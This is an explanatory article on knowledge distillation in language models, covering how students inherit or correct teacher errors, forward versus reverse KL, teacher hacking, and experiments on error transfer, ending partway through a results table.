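# How distilled language models inherit their teacher's errors, and teacher hacking

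## What does a distilled student learn from its teacher?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, and the usual aim is a student that costs less to run and performs nearly as well. Developers also use distillation to merge several specialist models into one. In both cases, the student is trained to match another model's output, including its mistakes.

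Distillation is now common. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post mainly about rivals distilling Anthropic's models without permission. Elon Musk testified in his court case against OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI companies generally distil one another's models, according to a 2026 commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found distillation in mainstream industrial use in China, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* (The Straits Times, November 2026).

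The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six smaller models that learned from two larger ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports distilling more than ten specialist teachers into a single student, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports doing the same with seven. According to a Russian-language news report, *Thinking Machines Lab выпустила открытую Inkling-Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling-Small in July 2026 after training it with the larger Inkling as its teacher and then for two more weeks on programming tasks.

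### Hard and soft targets

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (more than 100,000 of them in DeepSeek-V4). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the next-token probabilities:

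$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is everything in the response before it.

Suppose a teacher is asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and it gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 and Canberra 0.3. The right answer is Canberra, so the teacher has an error that the student could learn. The student starts at 0.5 for each answer.

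One way to train the student is to have the teacher write answers and treat them as correct. The teacher's tokens then serve as hard targets. Write T(a) for the teacher's probability of token a at some point in a text, and S(a) for the student's. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the token the teacher wrote:

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log S(y_t)$$

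If the teacher wrote "Sydney", the student's loss is 0.69 at its starting probability of 0.5, and it would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. (All logarithms here are natural.) The other way is to train on the teacher's probabilities themselves, which then serve as soft targets:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{a} T(a) \log S(a)$$

A soft target carries more information per example than a written answer. The answer contains only "Sydney", while the soft target also records that Canberra had the second-highest probability, 0.3. But a developer needs the teacher's internal scores to use soft targets, and one who distils somebody else's chatbot usually has only its text.

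Whether a student trains on sampled answers or soft targets can make little difference to the errors it inherits. If the teacher answers the question 1,000 times by sampling, about 700 answers will be "Sydney", and the student that fits those answers best will give Sydney a probability of about 0.7. Training on soft targets gives the same result. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a practical guide to the method, makes the general point that training on sampled sequences has the same objective as training on full probabilities. The result changes when the developer keeps only the teacher's most likely token, which *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) calls hard distillation. Then all 1,000 answers are "Sydney", and the best-fitting student gives this wrong answer a probability of 1, up from the teacher's 0.7.

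### Who writes the training text

Both losses compare student and teacher at a given point in a text, but neither specifies where the text comes from. In offline distillation, the teacher writes a fixed set of responses beforehand, and the student trains on that set repeatedly. In online distillation, either the teacher or the student writes new responses to each batch of prompts throughout training. If the student writes them, the teacher scores every token, and the method is called on-policy distillation. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a "policy" is a model's rule for choosing what to do next. Papers often use "off-policy" for text that the current student did not write.

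In on-policy distillation, the student trains on text it writes itself, because its own mistakes lead to situations that never appear in the teacher's text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this concern to 2011 work on imitation learning by Ross and colleagues. If an imitator errs at a small rate ε in situations the expert visits, its total error over T steps grows in proportion to εT² in the worst case, because one early mistake can lead to errors at every later step. Thinking Machines Lab compares training on the teacher's text to watching a chess grandmaster, whose board positions a novice will rarely reach, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

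In Thinking Machines Lab's version, the student writes a response, known as a rollout. In a single pass, the teacher then computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens. The reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning update trains the student on these rewards.

Those scores reflect how probable each token is in context according to the teacher model, not whether the token is correct. The guide illustrates this with a puzzle about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. A small student model treats the puzzle as pure arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher, which solves the puzzle correctly, heavily penalizes the tokens that begin the misguided lines of reasoning. It gives almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer follows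 predictably from what the student had already written.

On-policy distillation is appealing largely because it takes less computing time than reinforcement learning. According to Qwen team figures quoted by Thinking Machines Lab, on-policy distillation brought a model to 74.4 per cent on AIME'24, a mathematics competition test, in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per cent in 17,920 hours. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes using offline distillation first, to give the small models basic reasoning skills, and then on-policy distillation.

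### Forward and reverse KL

The standard measure of mismatch between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided, so distillation has two versions to choose from:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a T(a) \log \frac{T(a)}{S(a)} \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a S(a) \log \frac{S(a)}{T(a)}$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, and reverse KL over the student's. For the Australian question, with the teacher at 0.7 and 0.3 and the student at 0.5 and 0.5:

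- Forward KL: 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5) = 0.236 − 0.153 = 0.082 (after rounding)
- Reverse KL: 0.5 × log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) = −0.168 + 0.255 = 0.087

Forward and reverse KL are almost equal here, but they differ more when the teacher is nearly certain. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the student still gives each 0.5, forward KL is 0.64 and reverse KL is 1.61. Reverse KL is higher because it heavily penalizes the student for putting half its probability on an answer the teacher almost never gives. Forward KL heavily penalizes the opposite error, when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. It is infinite if the student gives zero probability to any answer the teacher might give.

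The difference between forward and reverse KL matters most when the student is too limited to match its teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher whose probability distribution has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Forward KL makes the student cover both peaks, so it also puts probability in the region between them, where the teacher puts little. Reverse KL makes the student fit one peak and leave out the other, which is called mode-seeking.

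Forward KL is an average over the teacher's choices and reverse KL is an average over the student's, so each is naturally estimated from text written by that model. Offline distillation trains on the teacher's text and so usually uses forward KL, while on-policy distillation trains on the student's text and usually uses reverse KL. Di, Li and colleagues (2026) build their theory on this pairing in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*. The pairing is a convention, though, and some methods mix the two.

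Developers also differ in how much of the reverse KL they compute. *Motif 3* used only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. *DeepSeek-V4* compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary, on the grounds that the one-token shortcut gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable.

### Why the loss is lowest at the teacher

Distillation involves three distributions. The true distribution is the one training is meant to reach. For the question about Australia's capital, it puts all the probability on Canberra, while for a request to summarise an article, it spreads the probability over many good summaries. The teacher's distribution approximates the true one, and the student's approximates the teacher's.

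The soft-target loss splits into two parts, as Song and Zheng set out:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = H(T) + \text{forward KL}$$

H(T) is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. In the example it is 0.611, and adding the forward KL of 0.082 gives the student's starting loss of 0.693. Neither term includes the true distribution. The student cannot change H(T), so training can lower the loss only by lowering the KL, which reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Tiapkin and colleagues state this result for any per-token loss that is zero only at an exact match, provided the training text covers everything the teacher might write.

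Here are three possible students for the same question. The last column is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the student, so lower is better.

| Student: Sydney / Canberra | Soft-target loss | Forward KL from the teacher | KL from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.611 | 0 | 1.204 |
| 0.01 / 0.99 | 3.227 | 2.616 | 0.010 |

The student that is almost certain of the right answer has by far the worst loss, while the one with the best possible loss has copied the teacher's error in full and is further from the truth than when it started. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking when it happens over the course of a training run.

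On-policy distillation has the same effect on this question. If the student gives "Sydney" and "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the student's reward is log(0.7/0.5), or +0.34, for writing "Sydney" and log(0.3/0.5), or −0.51, for writing "Canberra". The update therefore makes the student less likely to write "Canberra", the correct answer.

Thinking Machines Lab describes reverse KL as "unhackable", in the limited sense that a low value always means a high probability of behaviour that the teacher favours. That is fair, but a KL of zero shows only that the student is as accurate as the teacher, so the developer has to measure the teacher's accuracy some other way. Standard on-policy distillation doesn't do this. As the AllSpark Team points out in *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), it applies the teacher's scores to every prompt alike, whether or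 not the teacher is reliable there. The *Motif 3* team even switched off automatic grading during distillation, so whatever its specialist models had learned from graded tasks reached the student only through their probabilities.

Real students do not reach the minimum of their training objective because their capacity and data are limited, and a better teacher does not always produce a better student. Song and Zheng cite 2025 experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which, for a fixed student size and amount of training, improving the teacher helped the student at first but could then make it worse.

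### More than answers, and more than one kind of error

A student learns more from its teacher than the teacher's final answers. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared two kinds of teacher, one trained with the same recipe as the student and one given additional reinforcement learning on top. Each was distilled on problems that both teachers solved, and separately on problems that both failed. The teacher with the extra training improved its student even when it had failed every training problem, while the same-recipe teacher was ineffective even when it had solved them all. Presumably the teacher's token-by-token probabilities carry information about how to work through a problem, which can be useful even when the final answer is wrong. By the same logic, a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that everything else in the probabilities is sound.

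It helps to distinguish between kinds of error. The simplest is a false statement, such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney". Researchers call a false statement a hallucination when it sounds plausible, and they use the same word when a summary adds something its source text does not support. A bias is harder to see because it is a pattern across many responses. A teacher that nearly always writes "he" for a surgeon may produce no single sentence that anyone could mark as wrong. A model's confidence can also be wrong, whether or not its answers are false or biased. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of its answers but is right 70 per cent of the time is badly calibrated, even on the questions it gets right. These errors can occur separately. Thinking Machines Lab cites a 2023 finding by Gudibande and colleagues that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence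 without its factual accuracy.

Not every error in a student comes from its teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small beats its teacher, Inkling, on a test of fixing real software, 80.2 per cent to 77.6, but scores 20.6 per cent against Inkling's 43.9 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. On many of those factual questions, the teacher had the right answer and the student failed to learn it. Inkling-Small has less than a third of Inkling's parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, which probably explains much of the gap.

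## When does a student correct its teacher's errors instead of copying them?

A student sometimes gets right what its teacher got wrong. Whether it does depends mostly on whether the teacher's errors follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

Imagine two teachers that each answer 10,000 questions of the form "Is this animal a mammal?" and get 80 per cent right. The careless teacher makes mistakes at random, with a 20 per cent chance of a wrong answer on every question. The ignorant teacher classes whales, dolphins and seals as fish. It gets every question about them wrong, which is 20 per cent of the total, and answers the rest correctly.

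The careless teacher's student is trained on many questions about dogs, and about 80 per cent of the answers are "yes". The student that fits those answers best gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. If it always gives its most probable answer, it is right about dogs every time. The same is true for every other animal, so the student scores 100 per cent where its teacher scored 80. The ignorant teacher's student is trained on answers that are "no" for every whale, so it learns "no" and scores 80 per cent, however many more answers it is trained on.

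The number of examples matters only for the random slips. If a student has three of the careless teacher's answers about an animal and goes with the majority, it is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. More answers bring this down quickly:

| Answers seen per animal | Chance of error, careless teacher | Chance of error on sea mammals, ignorant teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
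| 3 | 10.4% | 100% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 100% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 100% |

Averaging helps only if the right answer is still the teacher's most common one. The teacher in the Australian example writes "Sydney" 70 per cent of the time, so collecting more of its answers makes a majority for Sydney more certain. Even when the teacher is usually right, a student that gives the correct answer "yes" a probability of 0.8 will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, like its teacher, if it samples its answers instead of choosing the most probable one. And a student with enough capacity to memorise each of the 10,000 answers can memorise the slips too.

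In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) use very simple neural networks to study an ignorant teacher, one that cannot represent a factor the truth partly depends on. They prove that making this factor stronger moves the student further from the truth but leaves its distance from the teacher exactly the same at every point in training. A developer who watched only the training loss would see the same curve for a sound teacher and for one that misses a large part of the task. Hara and Hino contrast this with older work on linear models, in which imperfect teachers were scattered around a true one and a student could end up closer to the truth than its teacher if the learning rate (the size of each training step) was right.

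### The teacher as an estimate of the true probabilities

Most real teachers make both random and systematic errors. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the two together. It studies classifiers, models that choose from a fixed list of labels, and treats the teacher's probabilities as an imperfect estimate of the true ones.

Suppose 80 per cent of photos with a certain blurry look show wolves and the other 20 per cent show dogs. A training label for such a photo records only one animal. A teacher that supplied the true probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, would give the student a steadier signal. Menon and colleagues call this ideal a Bayes teacher and prove that the student's training loss never varies more with it than with ordinary labels, and usually varies less.

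For an imperfect teacher, they bound the gap between the loss that the student trains on and the loss it would have on the true distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{distilled loss} - \text{true loss})^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{V}\big[p_t(x)\cdot \ell(x)\big] + O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x) - p^*(x)\rVert\big)^2$$

Here N is the number of training examples, p_t(x) is the teacher's list of probabilities for input x, p*(x) is the true list, and ℓ(x) is the student's loss for each possible label. The first term on the right is random variation, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the teacher's distance from the truth, which more examples don't reduce because the term does not contain N.

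The blurry photos show how the two terms trade off. Suppose the teacher gives "wolf" a probability of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.8. Its squared error is 0.01, no matter how often the student queries it. An estimate made by counting N true labels has an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 / N, or 0.16/N. With four labels that is 0.04, so the teacher is more accurate. With 16 labels the two errors are equal, and with 100 the count's error is 0.0016, so the student would do better to learn from the labels than from the teacher.

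Menon and colleagues also split the teacher's error into bias, which would remain if one trained the teacher many times and averaged the results, and variance, which is the variation between those training runs. Neither part shrinks with more student data. Even an error that arose by chance in the teacher's training is systematic for the student, because the teacher repeats it every time.

This account helps to explain why a more accurate teacher can produce a worse student. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing depth on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photos in 100 categories, and used each to teach the same shallow student. Deeper teachers picked the right label more often, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. The bound is only an upper limit, and Menon and colleagues say it may be loose, so it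 doesn't prove that a teacher with poor probabilities must harm its student.

Later work has mostly supported and refined this view. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reports that teachers whose predictions are closer to the true probabilities make the student's training less noisy and its final accuracy higher. A review, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), concludes that the weight a developer gives to the teacher should ideally vary from case to case, since a teacher can be reliable on some inputs and not on others. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes a result that distillation cannot beat training on true answers when there are more training examples than parameters, but a well-chosen teacher can lower the student's error when there are fewer.

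### Students that fail to copy

All this assumes that the student learns what the teacher teaches, but Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues showed in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that it often doesn't. They made the task as easy as they could by giving the student the same architecture as its teacher, a small image classifier. After 300 passes through the training images, the student's top answer matched the teacher's on only 78.95 per cent of them, rising to 83.3 per cent after 5,000 passes.

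The teacher's own weights (its parameters) would have been a perfect solution for the student. When Stanton and colleagues started the student a quarter of the way from random weights to the teacher's, training still settled on a different solution, but from 37.5 per cent of the way, the student reached nearly full agreement with the teacher. They concluded that the main obstacle is optimisation, meaning that training cannot find the matching student even when one exists.

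Imperfect copying can help a student when its teacher has little to offer beyond what the student could learn alone. In another of their experiments, a larger network taught a student of the same design, and the student was more accurate than its teacher when it had few images to learn from. Adding synthetic images made the student agree with the teacher more and lowered its accuracy towards the teacher's. When the teacher was a group of three networks with averaged predictions, which was much more accurate than any single student, closer copying went with slightly higher accuracy.

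Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found that students' deviations from their teachers follow a pattern, whereas random deviations would presumably just make a student worse. Across more than 20 combinations of models and data, including some text classification, students typically exaggerated their teacher's confidence. In the image experiments, when the teacher was unsure about an example, the student was often even less sure.

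Their explanation starts from the fact that ordinary training learns the strongest patterns in the data first. In the simple linear case they analyse, a model trained for time t learns a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern of strength λ. The weak patterns are already weakened in the teacher's output, and the student weakens them again when it learns from that output, so the two fractions multiply. If the teacher has learned 99 per cent of a strong pattern and 50 per cent of a weak one, a student trained for the same time learns 98 per cent of the strong pattern and only 25 per cent of the weak one.

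Distillation fades weak patterns, and wrong labels tend to be weak patterns because they do not fit with anything else. When Nagarajan and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-100 with some labels deliberately wrong, the teacher had low confidence in those labels and the student had even lower confidence. The student gained 3 per cent in accuracy over an identical teacher. But distillation also fades weak patterns that are real. In a separate test, it helped the student of a teacher that had fitted all of its training labels, but hurt the student of one that had fitted only half of them. Switching to the true labels partway through training helped when the teacher had not fully fitted its data. The student has no way to distinguish an error from a rare truth, and a systematic error that covers 20 per cent of the inputs is unlikely to fade because it is a strong pattern.

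A student can also have knowledge that its teacher lacks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on labels from much weaker ones, and the students consistently outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance when the training objective also rewarded confidence in its own answers. This was a large correction, but it still fell short of GPT-4's performance when trained on true labels. With further training, the students could also overfit to their supervisors' errors, becoming better at predicting the weak labels but worse at the task. In the mammal example, a strong student may already have learned that whales nurse their young, and a few labels may be enough to show it which question to answer. Training on thousands of labels that classify whales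 as fish can then teach it the supervisor's mistake.

### A better teacher can lower the student's reward

The classifiers in these older experiments trained on fixed inputs. In on-policy distillation with reverse KL, even a teacher that is better than its student on average can push the student in the wrong direction.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this with an example that has just three possible actions: an excellent one with reward 1, a mediocre one with reward 0.5 and a bad one with reward 0. (DAgger is the imitation-learning method from the 2011 work by Ross and colleagues.) The student's average reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.275, and the teacher's is 0.3 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.325. The student then takes one small step to reduce the reverse KL. To a close approximation, the step changes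 its probability for action a as follows, where η is the size of the step:

$$S'(a) = S(a) - \eta\, S(a)\left[\log\frac{S(a)}{T(a)} - \text{reverse KL}\right]$$

The reverse KL is the average of the log-ratios under the student's probabilities: 0.05 × (−1.792) + 0.45 × 2.197 + 0.5 × (−0.262) = 0.768. The rest of the calculation goes like this:

| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
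| Student, S | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Teacher, T | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| log(S/T) | −1.792 | 2.197 | −0.262 |
| log(S/T) − 0.768 | −2.560 | 1.429 | −1.030 |
| Change in S, per unit of η | +0.128 | −0.643 | +0.515 |

The student's reward changes by 1 × 0.128 − 0.5 × 0.643 = −0.194 per unit of η. When η is 0.1, the reward drops from 0.275 to about 0.256, and the probability of the bad action rises from 0.50 to about 0.55.

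The student chooses the mediocre action nine times as often as the teacher does, so reverse KL penalises that action heavily. Most of the probability it loses goes to the bad action, because the student already chose that one ten times as often as the excellent one.

A step on forward cross-entropy, the soft-target loss applied to the student's own text, instead moves each of the student's probabilities toward the teacher's in proportion to the gap between them. The changes are +0.25, −0.40 and +0.15 per unit of η, and the reward rises by 0.05. The bad action becomes more likely here too, because the teacher gives it a probability of 0.65. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind always raises the reward if the teacher is better on average. They assume that the texts used to compare the two models stay fixed during the step and that the student is flexible enough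 to move in the teacher's direction.

The example covers only one step. If this student kept taking small reverse-KL steps towards the same teacher, its reward would fall to about 0.23 and then rise to the teacher's 0.325, since both losses are lowest when the student matches the teacher. The dip matters more when training stops early or the student can't match the teacher. In experiments on science questions with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a method that Agrawal and colleagues built on forward cross-entropy averaged 76.1 per cent after five hours, against 73.0 for a reverse-KL method. Their method also traces later disagreements with the teacher back to earlier tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of loss.

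### Learning from a noisy teacher

In long texts, a teacher's random errors tend to accumulate before they can average out. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in distillation. At each token, the teacher follows a clean expert with probability 1 − η and some other distribution with probability η, where η is the noise level, not a step size. The student tries to match the clean expert, which it never sees.

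In offline distillation, where the student trains on text the teacher wrote, one error by the teacher can affect the rest of its response. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token response has about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000) of containing no errors. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of responses any offline method needs grows exponentially with their length, even if the student knows the exact distribution of the noise. If the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies what it would have written at each point, an error at token 50 affects the training signal for that token alone. The number of responses needed then grows no faster than the square of their length.

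These results assume that the student can represent the clean expert. When the noise is unknown, the proofs also require that the expert has a single correct token at each step and that the noise does not favour any one wrong token too strongly. If ρ is the largest share of the noise that can fall on one token, the condition is η(1 + ρ) < 1. This means that the correct token, whose probability is at least 1 − η, must be more likely than any wrong token, whose probability is at most ηρ. The careless teacher of mammals meets the condition because η is 0.2 and all the noise falls on one wrong answer (ρ = 1), which gives 0.4. The teacher that prefers Sydney fails because its η is 0.7, which gives 1.4. Without some such assumption, it may be impossible to tell the expert from the noise.

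Sriraman and colleagues also ran two small experiments comparing existing methods with their own variant, NAIL, in which the student always writes its most probable token during training instead of sampling. In the first, the task was to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. At each token the teacher had a 20 per cent chance of making its first error, after which it wrote only noise. NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Offline distillation and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher, so training on the student's own text was not enough by itself. In the second, which used school mathematics problems, the teacher sampled so randomly that it scored 0 per cent, and only the reverse-KL version of NAIL learned anything.

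One student learned mathematics from a teacher that scored zero, but the errors added to that teacher were all random. The experimenters added them by raising the teacher's sampling temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of tokens without changing their order. The most probable token at each point therefore stayed the same, and the student could still learn any errors the underlying model already had.

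### Students too small to match the teacher

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, drop the assumption that the student can represent its target. They ask how close a limited student can get to its teacher, compared with the best student of its kind. Their guarantee has this form:

$$\text{KL}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher}) \le C_1 \times (\text{best achievable KL}) + C_2 \times \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}$$

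Here T is the number of training texts, |Π| is the number of possible students and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The second term vanishes as T grows, but the first remains unless some possible student matches the teacher exactly. The main assumption is that rare texts with an enormous mismatch don't account for too much of any possible student's average mismatch. The constants C₁ and C₂ grow in proportion to how loose this assumption has to be. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can do better by more than a fixed factor.

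Common on-policy losses can fall well short of this. Liu and colleagues construct a case with two possible students, a good one and a bad one. The bad student often gets into a situation that the good one almost never enters and would handle terribly. If training starts with the bad student, it compares the two on the bad student's texts, where the good student scores worse, so training never switches to the good one. The remedy is to give less weight to texts that the student being evaluated would rarely write.

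They also find that on-policy distillation can need far more training text when the feedback is only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote, as in *Motif 3*, than when it includes the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, as in *DeepSeek-V4*. Training offline, on the teacher's own text, largely avoids this problem, provided no student is vastly more likely than the teacher to write any given text. With probabilities for the whole vocabulary, offline training can match the best on-policy guarantee.

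That seems to contradict the proof by Sriraman and colleagues that offline training can need exponentially more data, but the two results use different measures of success. Sriraman and colleagues measure the student's distance from a clean expert hidden behind a noisy teacher, while Liu and colleagues measure its distance from the teacher itself. A student could therefore meet the second standard perfectly while copying its teacher's errors, such as calling every whale a fish.

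## Which teacher errors pass to a student that trains on its own outputs?

With enough capacity and training, a student would learn all of its teacher's systematic errors under either forward or reverse KL, since both are lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. But training stops well before that, so which errors the student learns also depends on how quickly it learns each one. A student that trains on its own text learns a rare error much faster under forward KL than under reverse KL.

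### A list that ends one item early

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to make an error at a known rate and counted how often their students made it. The task was to score eight shopping products or customer reviews and return the scores as a JSON list. They fine-tuned each teacher (trained it further on examples of the task) on lists, 20 per cent of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then stopped early in 19 to 22 per cent of their sampled answers. The students had learned the task from complete lists and made this error at most once in about 800 samples.

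Each student then trained for 42 steps on 128 prompts per step. The student generated all the training text under both forward and reverse KL, so the two versions differed only in how they compared the student with its teacher. The table shows the rise in the student's error rate in percentage points. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Rise, forward KL | Rise, reverse KL |
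|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3, 3B and 8B | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B and 9B | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B and 9B | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B and 9B | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 |

The reverse-KL students did learn other things from their teachers. In the Qwen3 pair, the mismatch with the teacher fell by less than 1 per cent at the one token where the list either stops early or continues, but by 8.8 per cent over the rest of the text, mostly in the scores. Forward KL reduced the mismatch at that token by 72 to 80 per cent.

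Li and colleagues found the same split with a teacher that repeated a product's ID, and with two errors in SQL, a language for querying databases. Making the error more common in the teacher didn't make the student more likely to learn it under reverse KL. With a teacher that stopped early in 78 per cent of its samples, forward KL raised the student's error rate by 63 percentage points, while reverse KL left it at zero.

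Even under forward KL, students picked up the first wrong token more readily than the whole error. One teacher sometimes followed a database query with the sentence "This query returns the requested information." Its forward-KL students learned to keep writing after the query, but none of the 1,444 samples where they did so contained that sentence. Most contained a second query instead. The student writes its own training text, so it trains on the later tokens of an error only if it has already written the first wrong one.

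### Why reverse KL moves a rare token slowly

A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Under reverse KL, the average change in the score of token v is proportional to

$$S(v)\,\big(A(v) - \bar{A}\big), \qquad A(v) = \log T(v) - \log S(v)$$

A(v) is the reward for writing v, and Ā is the student's average reward over its own choices. The factor S(v) appears because the student is rewarded only for tokens it writes, and it writes v with probability S(v).

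For the shortened list, the choice after the seventh item is roughly between stopping and continuing. Say the teacher stops with probability q = 0.2 and the student with probability p = 0.0007. The student's reward is log(0.2/0.0007) = 5.65 for stopping and log(0.8/0.9993) = −0.22 for continuing. The reward strongly favours the error of stopping early, but the student stops only about once in every 1,400 times it reaches this point.

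Li and colleagues turn this into a speed for the log-odds of stopping, logit p = log(p/(1 − p)), where η is the learning rate:

$$\text{reverse KL: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\,(\operatorname{logit} q - \operatorname{logit} p) \qquad \text{forward KL: } 2\eta\,(q-p)$$

The logit of 0.2 is −1.386 and the logit of 0.0007 is −7.264, a difference of 5.877 before rounding. Per unit of η, the two speeds are:

- Reverse KL: 2 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 × 5.877 = 0.0082
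- Forward KL: 2 × (0.2 − 0.0007) = 0.399

Forward KL pushes the student towards the error almost 50 times as hard. The gap narrows quickly as the error becomes more common in the student:

| Student's starting probability | Push, reverse KL | Push, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.0082 | 0.399 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.380 |
| 0.03 | 0.122 | 0.340 |
| 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.200 |

Both pushes reach zero only when p equals q.

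Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) had already derived the student-probability factor for several distillation methods in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*. They concluded that a teacher has little power to introduce entirely new continuations in a single step. *D²-OPD* (2026) describes a distillation method that uses forward KL for this reason.

One finding seems to conflict with this. In Qwen3 models training on mathematics, *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that tokens to which the student gave low probability accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gradient, the adjustment that training makes to the scores. Li and colleagues reply that a rare token gets a large adjustment when the student generates it, but the student seldom does. Computing reverse KL over the whole vocabulary removes the randomness of sampling,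 but each token's adjustment still contains the factor S(v).

The formula gets the speed wrong, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For the Qwen3 student, it predicted a rise of 1.7 points after 42 steps, or 9.3 at ten times the learning rate, but the measured rises were 0 and 0.1. They also tracked 1,424 fixed points in texts where the list could stop early. The student's initial probability of stopping at these points ranged from about 0.00000002 to 0.012. The formula predicted that the change at each point would be nearly proportional to that probability, but the two were almost unrelated. One reason is that the same parameters serve every text, so training on one passage changes the model's behaviour in others. Another is that the optimiser, the software that applies the updates, rescales the step for each parameter.

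The formula predicted students' final error rates more accurately. For two students that began with error rates of 1.3 and 3.8 per cent, it predicted rises of 18.9 and 16.9 percentage points under reverse KL, and the actual rises were 19.8 and 16.5. Li and colleagues therefore rely on the formula for the direction of change and the end point, and make no claim about how quickly the error rate changes.

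### Changing the gradient at one token

Since the formula gets the speed wrong, it can't show by itself that the student-probability factor causes the split. Li and colleagues first ruled out some simpler explanations. At ten times the usual learning rate, reverse KL changed the Qwen3 student's parameters slightly more per step than forward KL did, yet it raised the error rate by 0.1 points, compared with 22.9 for forward KL. Forty-two steps were also enough for the student to learn the error, since ordinary training on the teacher's answers for that many steps raised the error rate by 10.1 points.

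They then intervened on the gradient itself. Using reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, they enlarged the gradient at the stop-or-continue token after the seventh item until it was as large as forward KL's would have been. They kept its direction and left the gradient at every other token alone. They also ran the opposite test, shrinking forward KL's gradient at that token to the size of reverse KL's. These are the numbers of samples with the error after 42 steps:

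| Training | Qwen3, of 4,000 | Llama, of 2,424 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 2 | 0 |
| Reverse KL, enlarged at the error token | 818 | 584 |
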